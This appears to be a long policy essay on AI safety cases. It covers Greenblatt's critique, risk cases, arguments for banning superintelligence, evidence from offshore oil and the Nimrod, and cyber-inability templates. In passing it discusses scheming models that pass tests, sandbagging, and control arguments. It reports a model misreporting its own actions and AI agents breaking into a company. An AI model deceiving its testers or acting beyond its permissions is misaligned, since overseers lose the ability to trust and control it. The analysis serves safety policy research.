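Greenblatt's (2025) criticism in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* concerns what a company would do if it couldn't write a good case. He considered a demanding kind of case, which might have to show that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing one if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts. To do so, they would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers and rule out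 scheming. Even if the evidence on scheming looked unusually good, he thought he might still put its probability at around 3%.

He also expected that no company without a safety case would pause on its own, since the pause needed to produce one could last years and would end the company's chance of competing. He thought the more responsible companies probably shouldn't pause alone anyway, because they could use their models to reduce the risks that others create.

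Anthropic later dropped its commitment to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, which fits his prediction. OpenAI did pause training in August and September 2026, but those pauses followed incidents and signs of dangerous ability, and lasted only days or weeks. They are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a pause lasting years.

Greenblatt thinks that demanding a safety case could make companies' assessments less honest if they will go ahead regardless. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published the same year, he argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of explaining why a model is safe, while the company wants the document to make the model look as good as possible. Employees might then be less likely to look for evidence of danger.

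He would have companies publish a risk report that presents the strongest arguments for and against their AI being dangerous. It would describe incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and any risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Independent experts would review the report and anything the company removed from the public version. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write it. The report wouldn't have to give a figure for the risk, but it should contain all the significant evidence a reader would need to estimate one.

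Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that this lifts the burden of proof from developers. When evidence is scarce, a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop, while a report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. A company could also avoid looking for the evidence. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, and suggests they might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. But he expects companies to produce bad cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would persuade anyone to take strong action.

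Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what engineers call "paper safety". This is a good answer to his concern about what the document contains, but it doesn't change the company's reasons for wanting a favourable document. A regulator with the power to refuse consent would give the company a reason to make the case convincing, but could also increase the pressure to hide unfavourable evidence, so the regulator would need its own access to the company's records.

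### Putting the model on trial

Defenders of safety cases have several ways to make someone argue against a case. Its writers can search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. This helps with Leveson's problem, but writers who want the case to succeed may list only the doubts they already know how to answer. A written dissent by someone outside the team, as in OpenAI's procedure, is a stronger check because the dissenter has no stake in finishing the argument.

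Clymer and colleagues suggest a "risk case", a second document arguing that the system is dangerous, which would go further. The people writing it would have the same reason as Leveson's analysts to ask about new accounts, and they would supply the arguments for risk that Greenblatt expects a company to leave out. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep investigating after approval, and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. That would meet part of Feakins and colleagues' demand for attention throughout a system's life, though it would come too late to influence the design.

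Feakins and colleagues don't think the risk case is a good addition. They point out that Clymer and colleagues covered the idea only briefly, although the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, later cited it. Their main evidence against it is that Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who wrote the Nimrod report, proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, and authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They don't explain why. Risk cases could still be useful for challenging safety cases even if they failed as a replacement, so the rejection alone doesn't settle whether developers should try them.

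A trial would also need to give both sides comparable staff, time and access. Suppose 20 employees with full access spend six months on the safety case, and two outsiders write the risk case in a week from a summary. If the outsiders find nothing, readers may trust the safety case more than they should. Even if the outsiders find a serious flaw, the risk case will protect people only if the person who reads both documents is willing and able to stop the model.

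## The view that no safety case can be made for the most capable systems

Some researchers and politicians think that no available evidence could support the claim that an AI system more capable than its overseers is safe. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application for such a system, so a law requiring a safety case would amount to a ban until the science changed.

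The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has long held the scientific view underlying this argument. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, MIRI's Malo Bourgon wrote that after more than a decade of research, humanity was nowhere near solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) until someone can do it safely.

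Licensing is compatible with MIRI's position if officials are willing to refuse every applicant. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes a bill under which Congress would receive a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. The plan could include licences and tests for existential risk.

According to Common Dreams, Westover and Sheffield argue that regulating models one at a time is doomed to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in the future.

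### What the argument assumes

The argument combines three premises: the harm may be unlimited, the system may work against the test, and nobody understands the causes of a model's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he would accept some damage from OpenAI's training if it were well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay. He thinks the situation could be very different if the damage might be catastrophic. The severity of the worst possible outcome affects how strong the evidence must be, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

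Good test results are harder to interpret when the system is working against the test. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that a scheming model would recognise their tests and pass them as reliably as a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming is still 10%, and a thousand more passes wouldn't change that. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its own actions, so current tests can detect some deception. The worry is that later models could deceive well enough to fool the people who write the tests.

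Bourgon describes advanced AI systems as "akin to black boxes". Researchers can see a system's inputs and outputs, but the inside is only trillions of numbers. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. People wrote the procedure but did not design what it produced. Engineers can predict how a bridge will behave under an untested load because they know how steel bends and breaks, but AI developers have no comparable theory. OpenAI's monitors can look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, but recognising a known pattern is easier than predicting a new one.

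This also makes it hard to know when a hazard log is complete. Mowshowitz worries about how OpenAI's guidelines list risks, and a system more capable than the people who wrote such a list could find a way to cause harm that none of them had considered.

The argument for refusing every safety case is much stronger when all three premises hold. People already accept technologies for which one of them holds. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled explanation of how they work, but patients in trials resembled later patients, and a failure harmed one person at a time. Banks face thieves who study their defences, but the loss from a robbery is limited. A reactor accident can be terrible, but physicists understand the chain reaction, and the reactor does not try to deceive its inspectors.

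### How small the risk would have to be

A rough calculation shows what an unlimited harm could do to the standard of acceptability. It is only an illustration, and no regulator uses it as a rule. ONR's draft objective for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people is a probability of 1 in 10 million a year. Suppose the tolerated probability should fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so that the expected number of deaths per year stays the same:

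tolerated probability per year = (1 ÷ 10,000,000) × (100 ÷ number of deaths)

| Deaths | Tolerated probability per year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 trillion |

The tolerated probability of a disaster that killed everyone alive would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 8 trillion if the calculation started from ONR's basic safety level of 1 in 100,000. The proportional rule is a moral judgement. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because it also prevents all future lives, would want an even lower probability.

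No test could demonstrate a risk that low. A million independent copies of a system would have to run for more than two billion years without a disaster to support the claim with 95% confidence. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so they aren't independent. And a realistic test that found the failure would itself cause the disaster.

Nuclear engineers establish a risk of 1 in 10 million by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves with an understanding of how the reactor works, rather than waiting for accidents. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. An AI developer has neither well-understood parts nor a natural record of this kind.

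The writers of a safety case could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then at least 1 in a million a year, which is 800 million times the tolerated figure. To meet the target, the writers would need to be almost perfectly certain of their reasoning.

This last problem would affect any technology that someone could imagine ending humanity, so the calculation can't justify a ban by itself. There must also be some reason to take the disaster seriously. For AI, the reason is that a very capable system might pursue aims of its own and hide them, and we have no theory that could rule this out.

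### The Casar-Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both descriptions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

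Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This process resembles permissioning, but no safety case could earn permission for superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

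The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The six include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive people and to help design weapons.

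Reason argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with the research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. That could be true even if Reason is right about the leading models, because the bill could still allow ordinary software.

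To enforce a ban, officials would still have to test whether a system has a precursor characteristic, which a deceptive model might conceal. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer broke the law at least recklessly, whereas a safety case requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer. A ban could therefore be weaker than a safety case requirement when nobody knows what a model can do, although the bill's separate approval process would cover some of those models.

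A developer could satisfy a safety case requirement as soon as it had good enough evidence, whereas a permanent ban would last until Congress repealed or amended it. A ban would therefore be slower to change as the science progressed, but harder for companies to weaken by persuading officials to accept poorer evidence.

Reason's link to the text identifies the Senate bill as S. 5493. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Reason notes that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

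A similar British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill, and Parliament rarely has time to pass those. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it.

### What the replies answer

British safety law does not require zero risk, because ALARP weighs cost against gain, so failing to reach one in 10¹⁵ would not automatically make a system unlawful. This is a good reply to the severity calculation, but the duty is still demanding. If a regulator valued each life at £2 million, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people would be worth £16 billion, even before any allowance for gross disproportion. ALARP also requires an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk,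 which a developer can't reliably produce if the model may be deceiving its testers and nobody understands how it works.

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, 3 million more people would die during a one-year delay. By that measure, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 1 in 2,700. This standard is far looser than one in 10¹⁵, which weakens the claim that an unlimited harm justifies waiting for near-certainty. But a developer that wanted to proceed without waiting would still need evidence that the delay would reduce the risk by less than 1 in 2,700. Greenblatt thought he might put the probability of scheming at around 3% even after unusually good evidence. Not every scheming model would kill everyone, but his estimate suggests how much doubt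 could remain.

Rival developers complicate the comparison further. If a careless rival would otherwise build a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a careful developer could reduce the danger by building one with a 5% chance first. That works only if the careful developer's success stops the rival and someone can tell a 5% system from a 10% one, which opacity and deception make difficult. Sanders and Casar would deal with rivals through international agreements and export controls. Trump has instead told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

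Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If he is right that a halt is infeasible, governments may need another policy, but a safety case for superintelligence would be no easier to write. His claim that developers can build AI safely, however, contradicts the argument for a ban, because it implies that they can overcome deception and opacity. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't build it safely. But his claim that AI can be built safely is a judgement, and a regulator would need to see the evidence behind it.

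A developer could also work towards a case for superintelligence in small steps. It could make a case for using a slightly more capable model, with limited access, for a few weeks, and use what it learned to write the next case. Limiting what the model can reach would limit the harm it could do, and keeping each step small would make the new model more like one that researchers had already studied. This is the strongest reply because it addresses both the size of the harm and part of the difficulty of predicting how a new model will behave.

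The step-by-step approach deals less well with deception, since a model could behave safely at every step until it had enough access to do serious harm. The steps could also get larger as models speed up AI research. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even Amodei's proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Each safety case would have to show, before the next model was built, that the model's abilities would stay within the limits the developer's containment was designed for.

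## Whether binding safety cases reduced accidents in other industries

Proposals to make AI developers get their safety cases approved rely partly on the record of industries that already have this requirement. Britain's offshore oil industry is the most important example, and it became much safer after 1992. But companies and regulators changed many other things in the same years, and the published studies don't separate the effect of the safety case from the effects of those changes. In one well-documented failure in military aviation, a safety case missed the fire hazard that destroyed an aircraft.

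### Deaths offshore

Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, gives the number of deaths on or near British offshore installations from 1979 to 1990. A later series in Hansard (1999) covers all oil and gas extraction in Great Britain and leaves out the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha. HSE (2022) counted four offshore deaths in the ten years to 2021.

| Period | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
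| 1979 to 1987 | 74 | 8.2 |
| 1986/87 to 1991/92, without Piper Alpha | 45 | 7.5 |
| 1992/93 to 1997/98 | 17 | 2.8 |
| Ten years to 2021 | 4 | 0.4 |

About 29,300 people worked offshore in June 1988, according to Hansard (1989). Assuming a workforce of that size, the average death rate from 1979 to 1987 was about 28 per 100,000 workers a year. In the ten years to 2021, the rate was below 2 per 100,000, if the workforce was about the size implied by HSE's injury figures for 2021.

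These averages exaggerate the improvement, because the older figures include some helicopter crashes and the recent ones don't. Crashes at Brent Spar in 1990 and Cormorant Alpha in 1992 caused 17 deaths, probably more than a third of the 45 in the second row. SHP's *First fatalities for five years dampen offshore safety improvements* reports no offshore deaths between 2006/07 and 2011/12, although a helicopter bringing workers back from a platform crashed in 2009 and killed all 16 people on board. Without the two earlier crashes, deaths fell from about 28 in the six years before 1992/93 to 17 in the next six.

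The timing of the deaths also doesn't fit well with the idea that safety cases reduced them. One worker died in 1993/94 and one in 1994/95, while HSE was still assessing the cases, and five died in 1995/96, the year acceptance became compulsory. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and companies may have made improvements early because they knew the rules were coming.

The larger difficulty is that safety cases are meant to prevent disasters, while most deaths in an ordinary year have other causes, such as falls. British waters have not had another disaster like Piper Alpha. But even if one would have happened every 20 years on average without safety cases, there would still be about a 22% chance of having none in the 30 years after 1995.

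### Leaks of oil and gas

Disasters are too rare to measure, so HSE also counts hydrocarbon releases, which are mostly leaks of oil or gas, and classifies them as minor, significant or major. A major leak could cause another disaster like Piper Alpha if it ignited. The release records listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* begin in 1992, so they can't show how often platforms leaked under the old rules.

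*What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, reports that major hydrocarbon releases from UK offshore installations fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. HSE's provisional figures, in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), show no major releases in 2024 or 2025. There were 92 releases of all kinds in 2024 and 67 in 2025, compared with an average of 215 a year between 1992 and 2012. In February 2026, 500 kg of hydraulic oil leaked on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, and HSE classified the release as major, according to OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

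Part of the fall in the total reflects a shrinking industry, as British production peaked in 1999. Acheampong and colleagues allowed for this by estimating the number of releases per installation from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. The rate fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They believe this reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case.

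Their results give only weak support for that. All their data come from after 1992, so they have no earlier trend to compare with. The estimate also becomes much less certain once they add the price of oil, which affects how much companies spend and produce. One version of the model then gives a fall of 0.8% a year and another gives 5.1%, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no change.

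In the year-by-year estimates, the release rate stayed within about 10% of its 1995 level from 1996 to 2005, then was 26% to 42% below that level from 2006 to 2010. If getting a safety case accepted had been enough to reduce leaks, the rate should have started falling years earlier.

The later fall in leaks coincided with an inspection campaign. Over three years, HSE visited about 40% of Britain's 250 platforms, and in November 2007 it reported that nearly 60% of installations fell short of the desired standard for the physical state of the plant, according to Offshore Technology. All of those installations were legally required to have an accepted safety case. HSE had also set targets for reducing major and significant releases, according to its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*. The timing suggests that inspections and targets did more to reduce leaks than accepting safety cases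 did, although rising oil prices may also have given companies more money for repairs.

### Separating the safety case from everything else

While companies were still adapting to the new rules, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined 13 safety cases that estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Across the 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. These figures came from the companies' own risk models and assumed that the companies would complete all the planned work. HSE thought the regulations alone were unlikely to explain the reduction.

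The evaluation also included a survey of 21 companies by researchers at Aberdeen University. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, but ten of the other twelve said the main influence was Lord Cullen's report. Some managers thought the shock of the disaster had mattered most. Even without new regulations, companies had good reason to check their own platforms after seeing a competitor's destroyed.

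Several other reforms happened at about the same time as the safety case rules. In 1989 the government made companies fit emergency valves to their pipelines, which dealt directly with the burst gas pipelines that had fed the Piper Alpha fire. New rules that year gave elected safety representatives legal powers. In 1991 HSE took over regulating offshore safety from the Department of Energy. Between Piper Alpha and the end of 1995, the industry spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety improvements, and the researchers attributed just over half of that to the safety case rules.

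Other changes made the work more dangerous. Platforms aged, and in the 1990s the industry ran a joint campaign to cut costs. Acheampong and colleagues couldn't get data on companies' maintenance spending or on how HSE chose its inspections, so their model leaves out two of the most likely explanations for the trend. Researchers also have no comparison group, because the regulations applied to every installation in British waters.

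### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded that fuel probably escaped during the refuelling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. Design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed to the accident.

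The Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the Nimrod to comply with regulations introduced in 2002. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems, a defence contractor, wrote it with the ministry's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, another contractor, acted as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, which is the bias that worries Leveson.

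The review called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left open 40% of the hazards it had identified, left another 30% unclassified, and didn't make clear to the ministry how much work remained. The hot-air duct was among the unresolved hazards. The project team later rated the duct's risk as tolerable without analysing it properly, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The process had identified the right part of the aircraft, but none of the three organisations followed it up when they had the chance.

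The ministry was also reorganising and cutting its budget between 2000 and 2005. In a 2013 speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said the outsourced work had produced a large amount of paper stating that the aircraft was safe when it "manifestly was not". He blamed a fundamental failure of leadership, culture and priorities.

The Nimrod example shows that requiring a safety case can achieve very little, but it isn't a fair test of the offshore system, because the ministry owned the aircraft, flew it, set the safety rules and accepted the safety case. No outside body had the power to refuse approval, and the same is true of OpenAI's training runs.

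*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed plans for an independent airworthiness authority, a new system of "duty holders" responsible for safety, and a new approach to safety cases, which he had wanted to be shorter and written in-house. The new Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010.

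Feakins and colleagues cite one of the four rejected recommendations against risk cases. A presentation by the authority (MAA, 2014) lists that recommendation as a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", so its rejection is weak evidence against the method.

### The American debate

The United States considered adopting safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The presidential commission on the disaster recommended an approach "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea" (Hopkins, *Explaining “Safety Case”*). William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said the death rate in the Gulf was five times the North Sea's, even though the North Sea is a harsher environment (OE Digital, *Safety case may be in store for US*).

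That comparison can't show that safety cases caused the difference, because Britain also had far more inspectors per offshore installation. It had about one for every three installations, while the United States had one for every 56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). Britain might therefore have been safer under either kind of rule.

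Rena Steinzor, a law professor, opposed importing the British system. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she doubted that it would work in America with fewer inspectors and more secrecy. A safety case typically runs to several hundred pages, and an inspector responsible for 56 installations could hardly examine each one closely. British offshore cases are also confidential, so residents and independent experts can't look for mistakes that an overworked inspector misses. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* called instead for better-funded regulators with more authority.

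The shortage of inspectors is a serious objection to safety cases, but it applies to prescriptive rules as well. Before a 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas, only a handful of the thousands of American refineries and chemical plants covered by the existing safety standard had received a comprehensive inspection. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, reported this in 2007, according to ISHN's *ALARP is needed*. Secrecy is easier to fix, because a law could require companies to publish most of a safety case.

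The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) took up the idea of safety cases after a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. Chevron had repeatedly failed to follow its own experts' advice to install a safer type of steel, according to KQED's *US Chemical Safety Board Delays Decision on Safety Regulations* (2014). The CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, argued that companies had a "default right to operate" and faced penalties only once something had gone wrong (EHS Today's *CSB Proposes Major Changes to California's Process Safety Management Regulations*). CSB staff compared what the existing rules had required of Chevron with what a safety case system would have required. Such a comparison can show that a regulator would have had the chance to insist on new pipes, but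 not that it would have done so.

In January 2014 the board postponed a decision on the staff's report, which urged California to adopt a safety case system. Only Moure-Eraso voted for the report. The board unanimously approved a revised version in November. Accounts of that version differ in emphasis. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) says it repeated the call for a safety case system, while Inspectioneering (2014) describes a call for California to strengthen its existing rules.

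California strengthened those rules in 2017 but did not make refineries wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. In March 2026 the CSB closed a recommendation to the state's governor and legislature with the status "Acceptable Action", according to the *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026). Offshore, federal regulators required companies to have safety management systems, but not safety cases that the government had to accept. Steinzor's doubts were therefore never tested in the United States.

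### When binding cases seem to have helped

The best evidence is that companies made safety improvements when a regulator questioned their safety cases before accepting them. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent offshore companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In response, companies installed new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes, among other changes. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE eventually accepted all 225 cases for existing installations, many only after the company had committed to major improvements.

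This links the need for acceptance to specific improvements, which the accident figures can't do. But HSE was describing its own work, and nobody measured how many accidents the changes prevented. The lack of refusals could mean that companies fixed every serious problem because they knew HSE could refuse, or that HSE was reluctant to shut down a platform.

The evidence that inspectors need to keep visiting after a safety case is accepted is moderately strong. Leaks fell during the inspection campaign, and many platforms with accepted cases were in poor condition. In 2024 nobody died offshore, but HSE still rated 30% of the topics it inspected as poor or worse, according to Astutis, a training company. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned that failure to isolate equipment properly, which began the Piper Alpha disaster, was still one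 of the main causes of releases.

Safety cases also seem to work better when the people who run the system help write them. The clearest evidence comes from the Nimrod, but that is only one accident. Offshore managers made a similar point in the 1995 survey. Many companies had hired contractors for their risk calculations and later moved the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the operations better and could answer questions afterwards.

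Experience in health care suggests that people who write safety cases also need the power to fix the hazards they find. In a British programme called Safer Clinical Systems, hospital teams wrote safety cases for particular parts of patient care. Elisa Liberati and colleagues analysed 13 of them and interviewed participants. The work helped staff find hazards they had missed, but it took scarce time and skill, and some of the hazards were beyond the control of front-line staff or even the hospital's board. Senior managers also had to choose between fixing a predicted hazard and fixing one that had already hurt patients. No regulator could stop a service over a weak safety case, so the study did not test the effect of making safety cases binding.

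Offshore companies had far more money for repairs, and some of their hazards were relatively easy to reduce. Three old platforms in HSE's sample of 13 accounted for 82% of the reduction in expected deaths. This suggests that a first safety case helps most where nobody has systematically looked for hazards before, although the figures are projections from a small sample.

There is much less evidence about involving workers. In the Aberdeen survey, 72% of the 1,102 respondents said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing risks. However, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. At a meeting in May 2025, the RMT union reported neglected maintenance and a fear of raising concerns, according to HSE's minutes (2025). Workers often see such problems before an inspector does, but none of these studies measured whether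 involving workers in the safety case reduced accidents.

We also cannot learn from these industries whether a safety case helps when nobody understands the hazard. Before the accidents on Piper Alpha, at Richmond and on the Nimrod, engineers already knew that gas explodes, that sulphur corrodes steel and that fuel can ignite on a hot duct. The people responsible could have prevented the accidents by acting on that knowledge.

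## What the safety cases written for AI models have shown

Researchers and AI companies have been writing safety cases for AI models since 2024, though most of the published ones are templates or sketches. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether the method works for a technology that its makers don't fully understand. Many depend on the claim that the model isn't capable of doing something dangerous, and that claim keeps getting harder to defend as new models come out.

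### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the model might cause one if left alone, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it.
- Trustworthiness, or alignment: the model could cause one but will consistently behave as its developers intend.
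- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They expected developers to work down this list as models became more powerful. Inability comes first because it requires the least understanding of the model. Testers only have to see the model fail at the right tasks, and they don't need to know why.

An alignment argument needs evidence that good behaviour in tests will continue afterwards. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. Users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, and a rare input that no tester tried could make the model misbehave badly. They think overcoming these problems for advanced systems will probably take fundamental research advances.

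They also rated 16 sample arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. One of the highest-rated relied on models writing out their reasoning where people can read it.

Developers have followed the predicted order fairly closely. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) observed that they still relied mostly on inability at the time. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It published its first full alignment argument that October. No published case appears to rest on deference, but OpenAI already uses models to monitor other models, so AI judgement supplies some of the evidence.

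### The cyberattack template

Buhl and colleagues included a short inability argument in their 2024 paper, with a list of dangerous abilities and evidence that a model lacked each one. They didn't claim the argument would be sound, even for the models of the time. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute now called AISI, then wrote a much more detailed version for cyberattacks.

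The safety case's top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. "Unacceptable" was deliberately left unquantified because nobody could reliably measure the risk from a frontier model, and tying test scores to a probability would have suggested false precision.

The developer divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, because it assumes that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

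The developer next chooses proxy tasks, safe exercises that stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses and another whether it can exploit them. The developer also needs to know how well people do without the model, because the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

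The developer then runs the tests in several ways, such as having people solve the challenges with the model's help, or having the model work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. The testers also have to show that they got the model's best performance. If the assumed attacker is sophisticated, that means improving the prompts, giving the model tools and training it on worked solutions until further effort makes little difference.

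Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the challenges using only the internet, and non-experts solve 5%. The model solves 12% alone, and non-experts who use it solve 18%. Both results are below 30%, so they support the claim that the model doesn't raise non-experts to the apprentices' level. The claim would still fail if real infrastructure were easier to attack than the challenges, or if someone found a way to raise the non-experts' score to 35% after release.

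Goemans and colleagues list many ways their argument could fail. Commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly. Testing skills separately might not measure what the model can do when it combines them. A government could train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen. They suggest outside checks and conservative thresholds for some of these problems, but leave others for the writers of a real safety case to address.

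The testers must also rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to do this. Their main check was to train the model on worked solutions, which would make it hard for a capable model to keep failing on purpose.

Novel attacks are a bigger problem because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The template relies on monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures are evidence that the company would respond to a novel attack, but the claim they are meant to support is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one, so Feakins and colleagues were right that an argument is missing. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and that a company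 has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. A company that has released its model for download can't effectively withdraw it.

### When the model can do the harm

Goemans and colleagues left autonomous attacks by AI systems to future research because such abilities were still speculative. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could no longer credibly argue that similar models were unable to attack a real company. In September, OpenAI also confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity.

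Once a model is able to cause a harm, better testing can't support the argument that it lacks that ability. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent the harm, that the model won't attempt it, or both. OpenAI pursued both arguments in August, according to Help Net Security.

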